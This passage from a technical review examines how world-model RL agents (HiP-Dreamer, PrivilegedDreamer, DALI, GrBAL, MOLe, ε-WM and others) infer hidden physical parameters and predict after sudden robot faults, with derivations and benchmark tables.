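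The agent then combines the 20 guesses by Bayesian aggregation, a method that Volpp and colleagues developed for another family of networks, neural processes. The method treats each guess as a noisy measurement of $l$, distributed as $\mathcal N(l,\sigma_n^2)$. With a Gaussian prior of mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, Bayes' rule gives a Gaussian estimate with

$$\sigma_l^2=\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}+\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}\right)^{-1},\qquad
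\mu_l=\mu_0+\sigma_l^2\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{x_n-\mu_0}{\sigma_n^2}.$$

The formulas apply to each of the 20 numbers separately. They weight each guess by its precision, the inverse of its variance. The precisions add up, so every extra transition makes the estimate more certain. (Gospodinov and colleagues print the variance formula without the outer inverse, which would make the estimate less certain with each transition. *Exploiting Inferential Structure in Neural Processes* (2023) gives the complete form.) With a completely uninformative prior and equal variances, the method reduces to a plain average of the guesses.

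The variances let the encoder ignore transitions that carry no information. If the agent sent almost no command to the front foot at some step, that step can't show whether the foot's motor works, so the encoder can learn to give that step's transition a large variance.

Finally, the agent feeds the estimate into the rest of Dreamer. During training it draws a random value of $l$ from the Gaussian and supplies it to the world model, the actor and the critic. The training objective is Dreamer's own, with $l$ as an extra condition:

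$$\sum_t \mathbb E\left[\ln p(o_t,r_t\mid s_t,l)\right]-\mathbb E\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(s_t\mid o_{\le t},a_{<t},l)\,\|\,p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},l)\big)\right].$$

The true perturbation appears in neither the reconstruction term nor the KL term, which pulls the predicted and inferred states together. The encoder is trained through the sampled $l$, so it learns to encode in $l$ whatever helps the world model predict. The actor and critic later train on $l$ without changing the encoder, so $l$ may omit a detail that matters for control but hardly affects prediction.

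At every step on the robot, the agent replaces the oldest transition in the context with the newest and computes a new estimate. In test episodes, it uses the mean $\mu_l$ instead of a random sample.

### Why the estimate lags

Suppose that the hidden parameter is a single number that jumps from 0 to 1 in the middle of an episode. Let the prior have mean 0 and variance 1, and let each transition's guess equal the true value at the time, with variance 1. Ten steps after the jump, the context holds ten guesses of 0 and ten of 1. The total precision is $1+20=21$, so

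$$\mu_l=\frac{10\times 0+10\times 1}{21}=\frac{10}{21}\approx 0.48,$$

which is about halfway to the new value. The estimate climbs by 1/21 per step and reaches 0.95 after 20 steps. That takes a full second on HalfCheetah and 0.16 seconds on Hopper.

The agent's stated uncertainty doesn't grow during the transition, because the formula for $\sigma_l^2$ contains the variances of the guesses but not the guesses themselves. The standard deviation stays at $1/\sqrt{21}\approx 0.22$ however much the guesses disagree. Ten steps after the jump, the agent's estimate is more than two standard deviations from both the old value and the new one.

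A steady perturbation of half the size would also produce an estimate of 0.48. If the parameter is a torque offset, an agent that relies on the estimate cancels only half of the offset. If the fault switches from one dead motor to another, the halfway estimate may not match any real fault. Dreamer's recurrent memory offers some protection because it processes transitions in order and can distinguish a recent jump from a steady middle value.

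Ignoring the order is correct as long as the physics stays constant. Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, base a whole memory design on this property. For a fixed hidden parameter, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(l\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\;\propto\;p(l)\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}p(s_{i+1},r_i\mid s_i,a_i,l),$$

where $x_i$ is now a whole transition. A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so shuffling the transitions leaves the result unchanged. Hwang and colleagues' model-free agent simply adds up an encoding of every transition since the episode began. In the Gaussian case, each encoding can consist of $x/\sigma^2$ and $1/\sigma^2$, and the two sums determine the estimate exactly. They tested the agent on Walker and Hopper with physical parameters that varied between 200-step episodes. Its return and learning speed were similar to those of agents with a recurrent network or a transformer,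 although with only three seeds.

Such a sum would respond slowly to a change in the middle of a long episode. If the physics changed at step 500, the old transitions would outnumber the new ones until step 1,000. Gospodinov and colleagues' window limits this problem to 20 steps. Within the window, however, the encoder computes each weight from a single transition, so it cannot give an old transition less weight when newer ones contradict it.

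They describe an unfinished remedy, an update that gives older transitions less influence. The update could, for example, multiply a transition's precision by 0.8 for each step of its age. The table compares the two estimates in the example above.

| Steps since the jump | Equal weights | Older transitions fade by 0.8 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
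| 20 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The fading estimate passes the halfway point after five steps instead of eleven, but its variance is 3.5 times as large because it effectively uses about five transitions. The prior also keeps it further from 1, though the actor could learn to correct for a constant bias. A short memory therefore works better when the parameter changes abruptly, and a long one when the parameter is steady but the measurements are noisy.

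### Results under changed physics

Gospodinov and colleagues compared HiP-Dreamer with the vanilla agent and the oracle, all built on the first generation of Dreamer, from 2019. They added a slowly updated copy of the critic and the second generation's way of balancing the two directions of the KL term, which they found essential for stable training on joint sensors. They report averages over ten seeds as learning curves rather than tables, so the ranking of the agents is clearer than the size of any gain.

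HiP-Dreamer clearly outperformed the vanilla agent on HalfCheetah with random torque offsets and on Hopper with changed mass and inertia. The gains were largest when the physics changed during an episode, and HiP-Dreamer came close to the oracle's performance.

Under the remaining changes on HalfCheetah and Walker, the three agents performed similarly, whether the physics changed between episodes or every 200 steps. The vanilla agent also adapted when several changes occurred together. Gospodinov and colleagues conclude that an ordinary recurrent model can learn to adapt to changed dynamics, and that a separate estimate gives equal or slightly better results.

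They don't explain why torque offsets and mass benefited more than the others. Knowing these two precisely may be more useful. An agent that knows a torque offset can cancel it, and a hopper that misjudges its own weight may fall, whereas a walker rarely needs to know the exact friction.

The vanilla agent's memory gives some evidence that it tracks the perturbation unaided. Gospodinov and colleagues projected the agents' internal states onto two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar points close together. Under changed physics, the vanilla agent's states formed groups that matched the perturbations. The groups were more distinct in the agents with a separate input. t-SNE plots can exaggerate the separation between groups, so they are weaker evidence than the returns.

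Some of the benefit may come from the sensors instead of the memory. In one test, Smirnov and colleagues used a point mass that a hidden force pulls towards one of four corners. The value of knowing the corner was 1.006 before they accounted for what the current state already reveals, and 0.109 afterwards. When they reset the position every ten steps, this value rose from 0.112 to 0.143. When they also reset the velocity to zero, it rose to 0.473, so most of the evidence about the force had built up in the velocity. HalfCheetah's observations also include velocities, and a steady wind changes them, so even an agent with no memory gets some information about the wind. The comparison is loose, because Smirnov and colleagues used random actions, while a trained cheetah's velocity also depends on its gait.

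### Changed goals

The agents' performance differed much more when the goals changed. Gospodinov and colleagues had HalfCheetah and Hopper run at a random target speed between −6 and 6 m/s, with negative speeds meaning backwards. In other tests, one robot had to learn several skills, such as standing, running and flipping. The vanilla agent did badly on all of these tests, and HiP-Dreamer largely solved the problem. It still had trouble with the largest sets of skills, where its encoder gave some skills overlapping descriptions.

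To find out why the vanilla agent failed, they gave reward prediction more weight in its training objective. The agent then performed worse and reconstructed observations less accurately. They suggest that training could not balance the competing terms in the objective, and that the agent may have overfitted to the rewards in each batch.

Another, simpler cause is probably that Dreamer's memory takes in observations and actions but not rewards, which the model only learns to predict. Wind affects the observations because it changes how the cheetah moves, but a new target speed affects only the reward. The vanilla agent therefore cannot find out its target during an episode, whatever the weights in its objective. HiP-Dreamer's context includes the rewards of the last 20 steps, so the comparison mixes the benefit of a separate parameter with the benefit of seeing the reward. Feeding the previous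 reward to the vanilla agent as an extra observation would separate the two.

HiP-Dreamer also failed when the target speed changed too often, which on HalfCheetah meant every 200 steps. Gospodinov and colleagues attribute this to slow aggregation, especially after large jumps near the ends of the range. If the agent's description of the task varies smoothly with the target speed, an estimate halfway between 6 and −6 m/s corresponds to a target of 0 m/s.

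But the old transitions leave the context within 20 steps, only a tenth of each 200-step stretch, so lag in the estimate alone seems too small to explain a breakdown. A cheetah running at full speed also needs time to stop and turn back, and some training sequences contain a change that the agent's single value of $l$ does not capture. HiP-Dreamer's estimate lagged by the same amount when the physics changed every 200 steps, but the agent did not break down. This is probably because it could also detect the new physics through its recurrent memory, whereas the context was its only source of information about a new goal.

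### Estimating named parameters

The agent in HiP-Dreamer decides for itself what its description contains. PrivilegedDreamer, the extension of DreamerV2 by Byrd and colleagues, instead estimates named parameters. The estimates pass through the agent as follows:

1. A recurrent network, separate from Dreamer's own, estimates the hidden parameter $\omega$ from the robot's states and actions.
2. This first estimate goes into the part of the world model that encodes the current state.
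3. A second network estimates $\omega$ again from the world model's internal state $(h_t,z_t)$.
4. The actor and critic receive the second estimate, together with the model's reconstruction of the sensor readings.

Both estimates train on the true value through two extra terms in the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{Dreamer}}+\mathbb E\left[\sum_t -\ln\eta(\omega\mid x_t,a_{t-1})-\ln p(\omega\mid h_t,z_t)\right].$$

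Here $\eta$ is the separate recurrent network, which also remembers earlier steps.

Byrd and colleagues tested the agent on five tasks with three seeds each. In Walker, ground friction varies between 0.05 and 4.5. In Pendulum, the pendulum's mass varies between 0.1 and 2 times normal. In Throwing, a paddle throws a ball of unknown mass at a goal. In Sorting, a robot arm has to move heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right. In Pointmass, the strengths of two motors vary, and the target position depends on them. The agent therefore needs the hidden parameter to know its goal in Sorting and Pointmass. The table gives mean scores and standard deviations after two million steps.

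| Task | PrivilegedDreamer | DreamerV2 | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 766 ± 20 | 716 ± 40 | 475 ± 13 |
| Pendulum | 563 ± 147 | 289 ± 214 | 455 ± 269 |
| Throwing | 789 ± 46 | 706 ± 26 | 946 ± 17 |
| Sorting | 555 ± 26 | 168 ± 33 | 75 ± 88 |
| Pointmass | 670 ± 14 | 488 ± 4 | 393 ± 210 |
| **Mean** | **669** | **473** | **469** |

PrivilegedDreamer's average score is 41% higher than DreamerV2's, but almost 60% of that gain comes from Sorting and Pointmass. On Walker, the only task here with a running robot, the gain is 7%. This agrees with Gospodinov and colleagues' finding that a separate estimate of the hidden parameter helps most when the goal depends on that parameter, and that a plain Dreamer already handles changed friction well. The large gain on Pendulum is uncertain because both agents' scores varied widely between seeds.

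Soft actor-critic easily won on Throwing. Byrd and colleagues suspect that the agent has only a few steps to estimate the ball's mass before throwing it, and that errors in the model's prediction of the ball's flight then accumulate.

They also removed parts of the agent to see which ones mattered. One version kept only the second estimate as a training target and never passed it to the actor or critic. It scored 442 on average, below plain DreamerV2. Passing the estimate to the actor and critic raised the score to 473, which only matched DreamerV2. The large gain appeared when they added the separate recurrent network. Without it, the estimate took more than 500 steps to settle in Pointmass, or settled on a wrong value, while the full agent's estimate was nearly correct after a few steps.

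These results suggest that Dreamer's memory does not identify hidden parameters well on its own. Plain DreamerV2 still did well on Walker, so the memory can apparently support a good gait without an accurate estimate of friction.

No task in the paper changes the physics during an episode. The separate network is recurrent and could learn to discard old evidence quickly, but training does little to encourage this if it never includes such a change.

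Training on named parameters has another drawback. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* that no fixed list of parameters covers everything that can happen to a robot, and that different causes can have almost the same effect. For example, a heavier payload and higher friction both make a robot harder to accelerate. An encoder that learns to reproduce parameter values may encode two robots very differently even if they move alike and need the same actions. An estimator trained only on friction would also have to represent a failed motor as some amount of friction.

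Xu and colleagues instead train a model-free agent's encoder to predict the next state, adding a contrastive loss that pulls together the descriptions of movements recorded under the same physics and pushes the others apart. They prove a bound on how much return the agent loses after the physics changes. The bound grows with the encoder's sensitivity to small differences in movement, which the contrastive loss limits. On MuJoCo tasks, their agent did better than agents that encode named parameters, including when the tests changed unmodelled parameters or varied the physics over time. The method doesn't need the parameters' values, but it requires knowing which training movements were recorded under the same physics.

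### Inference in newer agents

Röder and colleagues moved the idea to DreamerV3. Their agent, DALI, uses a transformer to turn a window of recent observations and actions into a short description of the physics. It trains this encoder to predict the next observation:

$$L_{\text{FD}}=\mathbb E\left\lVert o_{t+1}-f(o_t,a_t,\mathfrak z_t)\right\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathfrak z_t$ is the description. Unlike Gospodinov and colleagues' context, the window contains no rewards, which is enough for their tests because only the physics changes. In the best-performing design, the description enters only the part of the world model that encodes observations, and reaches the memory indirectly.

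Röder and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect DreamerV3's own memory to fall short. The memory has to hold the robot's posture, sensor noise and evidence about the physics in one vector of fixed size, so evidence about the physics may arrive late or get lost. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a short window of steps is enough to identify the physics. In their example, about 64 steps suffice, while DreamerV3's episodes last 1,000 steps. One assumption is that the robot's movements at distant times are nearly independent. The theorem concerns the information in the description, and they acknowledge that it doesn't cover the effect on the policy's return.

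Their scores show little sign of this bottleneck when training covered the physics. Every agent, including plain DreamerV3, scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on Ball-in-Cup and between 0.94 and 0.97 on Walker. The physics stayed constant during each episode, which gave a slow memory plenty of time to adapt.

DALI had a large advantage outside the training range only in Ball-in-Cup. The advantage also held there with camera images as input, with the best version of DALI scoring 96% higher than DreamerV3. Even there, a randomly chosen DALI run beat a randomly chosen DreamerV3 run only a little more than 60% of the time.

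Gospodinov and colleagues hold the estimate fixed during imagination, but the driving agent DynaDreamer updates its estimate at every imagined step (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Ego-Dynamics-Augmented World Model for Autonomous Driving with Zero-Shot Cross-Embodiment Adaptation*). It first estimates mass, inertia, tyre stiffness and a few other properties from the car's recent motion. It then predicts the car's next motion with simple vehicle equations plus a learned correction, and computes a new estimate from that prediction. In simulation, it completed 28% more urban driving tasks and 43% more highway tasks than the strongest alternative. On cars unlike those in training, its advantage over the same world model without the estimates reached 73%.

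DynaDreamer illustrates Xu and colleagues' point that different parameter values can have the same effect. In its basic equations, doubling a car's mass, rotational inertia and tyre stiffness all at once leaves its motion unchanged, so no amount of driving data could distinguish the two cars. The parameter estimates can still be useful, because both cars need the same steering. However, the tests cover differences between vehicles, not a fault during a drive. A hopping robot also has no comparably simple equations, because its contacts with the ground keep changing.

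Feng and colleagues tested their diffusion planner, Ada-Diffuser, in the harder case, where the hidden factor changes during the episode. Returns in their wind test are negative, so values closer to zero are better. When the wind changed between episodes, Ada-Diffuser scored −68.9, against −95.3 for MetaDiffuser, a similar planner that learns a description of each environment. When the wind changed at every step, Ada-Diffuser's score fell only slightly, to −73.5, while MetaDiffuser's fell to −105.6. Without its estimate of the wind, Ada-Diffuser scored −103.5 when the wind changed at every step.

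They also measured how well a simple linear model could recover the true wind from the planner's estimate. The error was 0.18 with the full method, 0.28 without the step that revises each estimate using the planner's own prediction of the next state, and 0.12 when they supplied the true next state. Lengthening the window helped only up to a moderate length, beyond which both the estimate and the return got worse.

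## How a world model's predictions fail after a sudden change

A fault that appears just before a world model begins an open-loop rollout affects every predicted step. The model may fail to represent the fault, or it may represent the fault at first and then lose that information during the rollout. In both cases its errors can grow with each step.

### A model that reads only the current state

TD-MPC2 has no memory, so its dynamics network makes the same prediction for a healthy cheetah and a damaged one in the same state. Training on perturbed robots doesn't solve this problem. A network that learns to minimise squared error settles on the average outcome over the perturbations $\theta$ in its training data:

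$$\hat s'=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid s,a)\,\mathbb E\left[s'\mid s,a,\theta\right].$$

In the dead-motor data of Zhang and colleagues, one of five motors is always dead. If the faults are equally common and the state does not show which one is present, the network predicts the average over the five faults, which is roughly what the robot would do if every motor delivered 80% of its commanded torque. That prediction is too high by 80% of the command at the dead motor and too low by 20% at each of the other four. For commands of size 1, the squared torque errors add up to $0.8^2+4\times0.2^2=0.8$, compared with 1 for a model that assumes all five motors work. In this example, training on faults removes only a fifth of the error, and the prediction does not improve, however long the motor has been dead.

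### A memory that hears only its own predictions

A recurrent model can do better because it can infer from recent movements that the front foot no longer pushes, and remember this. This is harder during a rollout, because a model such as DreamerV3 updates its memory from its own predictions rather than from new observations.

During a rollout, the model receives its own predictions instead of real observations, so nothing corrects its errors. If the predictions drift back towards the behaviour of an average robot, the memory receives states in which the foot pushes normally, which is evidence against the fault. Whether the memory retains information about the fault depends on training. A recurrent model trained only on one-step predictions from true observations never has to retain a correction without new observations.

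### How small errors accumulate

Suppose that a model makes an error of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and that one step of the dynamics can multiply a difference between two states by at most $L$. The error after $h+1$ steps is then at most $L$ times the error after $h$ steps, plus the new error:

$$e_{h+1}\le L\,e_h+\epsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad e_H\le\epsilon\left(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1}\right)=\epsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

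*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same rate of growth. The table shows the bound as a multiple of $\epsilon$ for rollouts of 3 steps (TD-MPC2's planner), 16 steps (DreamerV3's imagination) and 40 steps (Zhang and colleagues' tests).

| $L$ | 3 steps | 16 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 16 | 40 |
| 1.05 | 3.2 | 24 | 121 |

A hopper that is tipping over has $L$ above 1, because a small difference in tilt grows as the hopper falls. Damping and firm contact with the ground lower $L$. This fits the main finding of *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022). In its experiments, the system's own dynamics affected the size and shape of long-horizon errors more than the data or the model did.

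The bound is a worst case, in which all errors point the same way. A steady wind or torque offset comes close to this. If a model that doesn't account for the offset gets a joint's acceleration wrong by $b$ at every step of 0.05 seconds, its error in the joint's velocity is $0.25b$ after 5 steps and $2b$ after 40. Its error in the joint's angle grows from about $0.03b$ to $2b$, a factor of 64. Independent random errors would partly cancel, and the velocity error would grow less than threefold instead of eightfold. A dead motor falls between these two cases because the missing torque changes direction with the agent's commands during each stride, so some of the errors cancel.

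### Adapting quickly or lastingly

Researchers have tried to solve the problem by letting the model itself change while the robot runs. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, introduced two such models. The first, GrBAL, takes one gradient step on the last $M$ transitions before every decision:

$$\theta'=\theta+\psi\,\nabla_\theta\,\frac1M\sum_{m=t-M}^{t-1}\log \hat p_\theta(s_{m+1}\mid s_m,a_m),$$

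where $\theta$ now stands for the network's weights and $\psi$ for the step size. Ordinary networks improve little from a single step on so little data. GrBAL's training therefore chooses the starting weights $\theta$ so that the adapted weights $\theta'$ predict the next $K$ steps well, an approach known as meta-learning. After each decision, the agent discards $\theta'$ and starts again from $\theta$. The other model, ReBAL, has a recurrent network that learns its own way of adapting and stores the result in its hidden state.

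In one test, a joint of a HalfCheetah stopped working in the middle of a run. With the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours of experience each, both models earned more reward than one that didn't adapt and one that took gradient steps without meta-learning. The paper also tests a "model-based oracle", which trained on unlimited data from the test environment alone, much like the specialists described above. GrBAL outperformed this oracle when an ant-like robot lost the use of a leg mid-run. A single set of weights, however well trained, can't fit the robot both before and after the failure.

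These gains are relative to other world models trained on little data. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) found that the model-free learners PPO and soft actor-critic outperformed GrBAL and ReBAL on comparable faults.

Because GrBAL starts afresh at every step, it can't move far from its starting weights, which limits it when the new physics is very unfamiliar. Simply keeping the adapted weights causes another problem, because the model then forgets the earlier physics. Nagabandi, Finn and Levine (2018), in *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning*, addressed both with MOLe, which maintains several models and continues to adapt each one in proportion to how likely it is to apply. The probability of model $i$ combines how well it predicted the latest transitions with how much the agent has used it:

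$$P(i\mid x_t,y_t)\propto p_{\theta_i}(y_t\mid x_t)\,n_i,\qquad P(\text{new}\mid x_t,y_t)\propto p_{\theta_{\text{new}}}(y_t\mid x_t)\,\alpha.$$

Here $x_t$ contains the recent state-action pairs, $y_t$ contains the states that followed, $n_i$ is the number of steps credited to model $i$, and $\alpha$ controls how readily the agent adds a new model. MOLe adds a new model when it is more probable than all the others, and can return to an old model when the robot recovers.

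"Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning" tests MOLe on a six-legged robot that alternated between normal and crippled legs every 500 steps. A model that kept taking gradient steps did worse each time normal operation returned, while MOLe improved in both conditions. MOLe's formula for choosing between models also suggests why it can be slow to react. If $\alpha$, the prior weight on a new model, is 1, then after 500 steps under the same physics a new model has to explain the latest transitions about 500 times better than the current one before the agent adopts it. Until then, the agent adapts by taking gradient steps on the current model.

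### Eleven models on the same data

Zhang and colleagues included all three models in the most detailed comparison of predictions after sudden changes, which tests their own model, ε-WM, against ten others. Four of the ten are general-purpose: a Dreamer-style recurrent model, TD-MPC2, a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 40-step rollouts, and a plain feed-forward network. The other six adapt in some way. They are GrBAL, ReBAL and MOLe; MBCD, which switches models when it detects a change; GPMM, a mixture of Gaussian processes; and MTS3, which has a memory with a fast part and a slow part.

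Each neural network has about 0.70 million parameters, so size can't explain the differences between them. Every model observes 64 steps and then predicts the next 40 (2 seconds). The five simulated datasets cover HalfCheetah (two sets), two robot arms and Hopper. The sixth dataset is small, with 12 training flights and 14 test flights of a real aircraft.

The table covers the HalfCheetah set in which the dead joint changes. The mean error is the score described earlier, which gives more weight to early steps. The last column comes from a separate control test. The other models' returns were calculated from ε-WM's reported lead over each of them.

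| Model | Adapts through | Mean error | Error at step 40 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-WM | fast and slow corrections | 0.124 | 0.266 | 93.1 |
| ReBAL | recurrent state | 0.166 | 0.341 | 71.2 |
| TD-MPC2 | – | 0.192 | 0.370 | 59.9 |
| Feed-forward network | – | 0.195 | 0.306 | 67.9 |
| Dreamer-style model | recurrent memory | 0.197 | 0.311 | 35.8 |
| MOLe | lasting gradient steps | 0.204 | 0.726 | 79.3 |
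| MTS3 | fast and slow memory | 0.208 | 0.290 | −11.9 |
| GrBAL | temporary gradient steps | 0.210 | 0.402 | 58.2 |
| TD-MPC2, 40-step training | – | 0.212 | 0.279 | 52.2 |
| MBCD | switching models | 0.245 | 0.388 | −2.8 |
| GPMM | mixture of models | 0.395 | 1.944 | −8.7 |

The Dreamer-style model's memory gave it no advantage over the feed-forward network, which can't detect the fault. Part of the reason may be that the feed-forward network trained directly on 40-step rollouts, while the Dreamer-style model used its usual reconstruction objective. Longer training rollouts improved TD-MPC2's predictions at step 40 but made its earlier ones worse.

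ε-WM had the lowest mean error on all five simulated datasets, with a lead of 16% to 34% over the best competitor, which was always ReBAL or MOLe. On the real flights its lead over MOLe was 13%, and the 95% interval for that difference included zero. The feed-forward network came next, ahead of ReBAL, so adapting brought smaller benefits there than in simulation.

Some models fail much more severely. On the UR5e arm, one of MBCD's five training runs diverged, raising MBCD's average error at step 40 to about 172,000. MOLe's errors also grew enormously when Zhang and colleagues scaled the cheetah's mass, damping and gravity beyond the training range. On the same test, ε-WM's lead over ReBAL shrank to 6%, with an interval that included zero.

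### The fast and slow corrections in ε-WM

ε-WM contains three networks, called experts, that predict the next state. Their weights stay fixed after training. While the robot moves, each expert compares its prediction with the state that follows, and the error $\varepsilon_j$ at step $j$ updates two small memories, a fast state $F$ and a slow state $c$. In simplified form, the updates are

$$F_{j+1}=0.8\,F_j+0.2\,u(\varepsilon_j),\qquad c_{j+1}=\tanh\big(c_j+g_j\,m(\varepsilon_j)\big).$$

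The functions $u$ and $m$ are learned. The gain $g_j$ is large when the slow state is uncertain and small when the errors are noisy, as in a Kalman filter. The fast state loses a fifth of its value at every step, so it soon fades after a bump. The slow state has no such decay, and a persistent error keeps adding to it. The fast and slow memories both correct the expert's prediction. A third memory, the routing memory, uses the errors to give more weight to whichever expert fits the current physics.

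Once the rollout starts, no new errors arrive. The slow state and the routing memory stay fixed, but the fast state keeps decaying, and only 13% of it is left by the tenth predicted step. The fast correction therefore acts mainly on the early steps and the slow correction on the later ones.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by switching off each model's adaptation and measuring how much the error grew. The table gives the share of the error that adaptation removes 20 to 30 steps after a lasting change. The ε-WM figures are averages over the five simulated datasets. The ranges for the other two models cover the datasets on which each was the strongest competitor.

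| Model | Step 1 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|
| ReBAL (both cheetah sets, UR5e arm) | 38–69% | 1–9% |
| MOLe (Panda arm, Hopper) | 32–34% | 27–33% |
| ε-WM | 50% | 33% |
| ε-WM without the slow correction | 49% | 11% |
| ε-WM without the fast correction | 35% | 32% |
| ε-WM with all memories decaying | 50% | 4% |

ReBAL detects changes quickly, but by the end of the rollout it has lost almost everything it learned. This is expected, since its own predictions keep overwriting its recurrent state. Its original training objective, which Zhang and colleagues kept, uses one-step predictions from true states. MOLe's correction lasts because it is stored in weights that stay fixed during the rollout. But in the first four steps after a change, MOLe's adaptation removed only 14% of its step-1 error on the Panda arm and none on Hopper, while ε-WM's adaptation removed 37% and 24%.

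The last row is the best evidence for the explanation. When the slow state and the routing memory decayed at the same rate as the fast state, with the rest of the model unchanged, ε-WM lost nearly all of its advantage at step 40.

On the cheetah, the fast correction concentrates on the failed joint after the model observes the change. Two of the 17 state variables describe that joint, so an even spread would put 12% of the correction there. The joint's share is 9% before the model observes the change, 34% after two steps and 51% after eight. A linear classifier could also identify the failed joint from the fast state with a balanced accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.2 for guessing.

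Adaptation can briefly make predictions worse, because at the moment of the change the fast correction still fits the old physics and on average pushes the prediction slightly away from the truth. It starts to help one observed step later. The routing memory reaches half of its eventual effect after about three steps, and the slow correction after about seven (0.35 seconds).

The slow state also must not shift in response to brief disturbances. On the arms and Hopper, it moved 1.4 to 1.9 times as far in the four steps after a lasting change as in the four steps before. After a brief disturbance, it moved no farther than before. Error size alone does not explain this difference, because an impact caused a larger initial error than a lasting change but shifted the routing memory less.

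No model in the study receives the true perturbation, so it is unclear how much of ε-WM's remaining error of 0.124 a better model could remove. Some of it is unavoidable, because in some test windows the joint switches during the 40 predicted steps. To isolate the effect of the change, Zhang and colleagues simulated each recorded future again with the old physics parameters, then measured how much of that effect each prediction contained. On the cheetah sets and Hopper, the strongest competitors' predictions contained 87% of it at step 1 and 57% at step 40. ε-WM's predictions contained 87% and 65%, so it also loses much of the effect over the 40 steps, which span two seconds.

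### From prediction to control

In the control test, a HalfCheetah has to run forward for 240 steps with one dead joint, and the fault moves to another joint at steps 40 and 140. All eleven models use the same planner. At each step, it tries 500 action sequences of 30 steps in each of five rounds, scores them by predicted forward speed minus a penalty for effort, and executes the first action of the resulting sequence. ε-WM had the highest mean return, 93.1, which was 13.8 above that of MOLe, the second best. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between accuracy and return was 0.75, so more accurate models tended to control the robot better.

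The relationship is weaker than it appears from this number. Seven models have mean errors between 0.192 and 0.212, yet their returns range from the worst, MTS3's −11.9, to the second best, MOLe's 79.3. Without ε-WM, the correlation falls to 0.66. Using the error at step 40 instead of the mean error lowers the correlation to about 0.15. The planner executes only one action before it observes the robot again, which may be why early accuracy matters more here.

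The robot also hardly ran. A return of 93.1 over 240 steps is 0.39 per step. Because commands lie between −1 and 1, the effort penalty is at most 0.25 per step, so the average speed was no more than about 0.64 m/s. Gospodinov and colleagues gave the same robot target speeds of up to 6 m/s. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on recordings of pre-planned action sequences, not on data from a skilled runner, so the models had little opportunity to learn what fast running looks like. The differences in return are also uncertain, since the 95% interval of ε-WM's lead was not entirely above zero for six of the ten competitors.

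### Does prediction error forecast failure?

Other studies have found little connection between prediction error and planning success. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested models that plan from camera images on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. They ran 256 trajectories in each of four settings, from familiar expert data to random behaviour with changed colours, shapes and sizes. Prediction errors rose as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

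This doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.75, because Zhang and colleagues compare the average errors of different models, whereas Maes and colleagues compare individual runs of one model. A more accurate model may plan better on average even if its error in a given run doesn't predict whether that run will fail. The shifts also differ, since Maes and colleagues mainly changed the look of the scene and not its physics. Their results are a reason to doubt that a tester could use prediction error to warn that an individual run will fail, but they don't show whether the same is true after a motor dies or the body becomes heavier.

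A more accurate world model doesn't always plan better. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three saved versions of a world model whose one-step errors differ by up to a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better at a short planning horizon, but at a long horizon the two most accurate did worse than random actions.

Lower prediction error may not improve planning, because many errors don't affect which action the agent chooses. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) examines 55 world models, mostly grid worlds with errors added on purpose. Total error predicted planning success poorly, while a measure restricted to decision-relevant errors predicted it well. In one comparison, two models differed by only 1% in total error, but one planned perfectly and the other's success rate was 60 points lower. Part of ε-WM's advantage in prediction error on the cheetah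 may also have little effect on planning. Starting four steps after a change, 54% of its lead over ReBAL comes from the angle and velocity of the failed joint, but the planner's score counts only forward speed and effort. The joint still affects that score indirectly, through the robot's gait.

Planning also changes which errors matter. The planner looks for sequences with high predicted scores, and a sequence can score highly because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. If 500 sequences were equally good and the model's scoring errors were random, the top-scoring one would be overrated by about three standard deviations of that error. With a dead motor the errors aren't random, because an outdated model overrates the sequences that rely on that motor. Average error on recorded actions can miss this, since the recordings contain few of the sequences the planner would score highly.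 *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a related tendency in video models of robots, which often predicted success for actions that should fail, such as a grip that is too weak. The tests changed the actions but not the physics.

### How far the comparison reaches

The ε-WM study compares small reimplementations, not complete agents. The Dreamer-style model has no actor. The TD-MPC2 version plans without its value function and has an added decoder, because the original does not reconstruct the sensor readings used for scoring. The ranking therefore applies to dynamics models of this size, and the full agents could rank differently.

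Zhang and colleagues designed the test on which their own model did best. As precautions, they chose all settings without the test data, used five seeds in simulation and made the models the same size. But they trained ε-WM on rollouts with the same horizons as the main score, and ReBAL, GrBAL and MOLe on one-step predictions. The feed-forward network shared ε-WM's objective, which helps to separate the effect of the objective from that of the model itself. On the cheetah with a dead joint, the network's error was still 57% higher than ε-WM's, so the objective alone can't account for ε-WM's lead. On the Panda arm, the network's error was only about a quarter of the Dreamer-style model's, which suggests that much of the gap between general-purpose models there comes from how they were trained. ε-WM's lead was about 34% on Hopper and the Panda arm, for which Zhang and colleagues devised the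 perturbations themselves, and 26% and 16% on the two cheetah sets, which follow earlier protocols.

Because all eleven models had trained on the faults, their errors are probably smaller than those of a world model trained only on a healthy cheetah.

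## Agents trained on the unchanged robot and then perturbed

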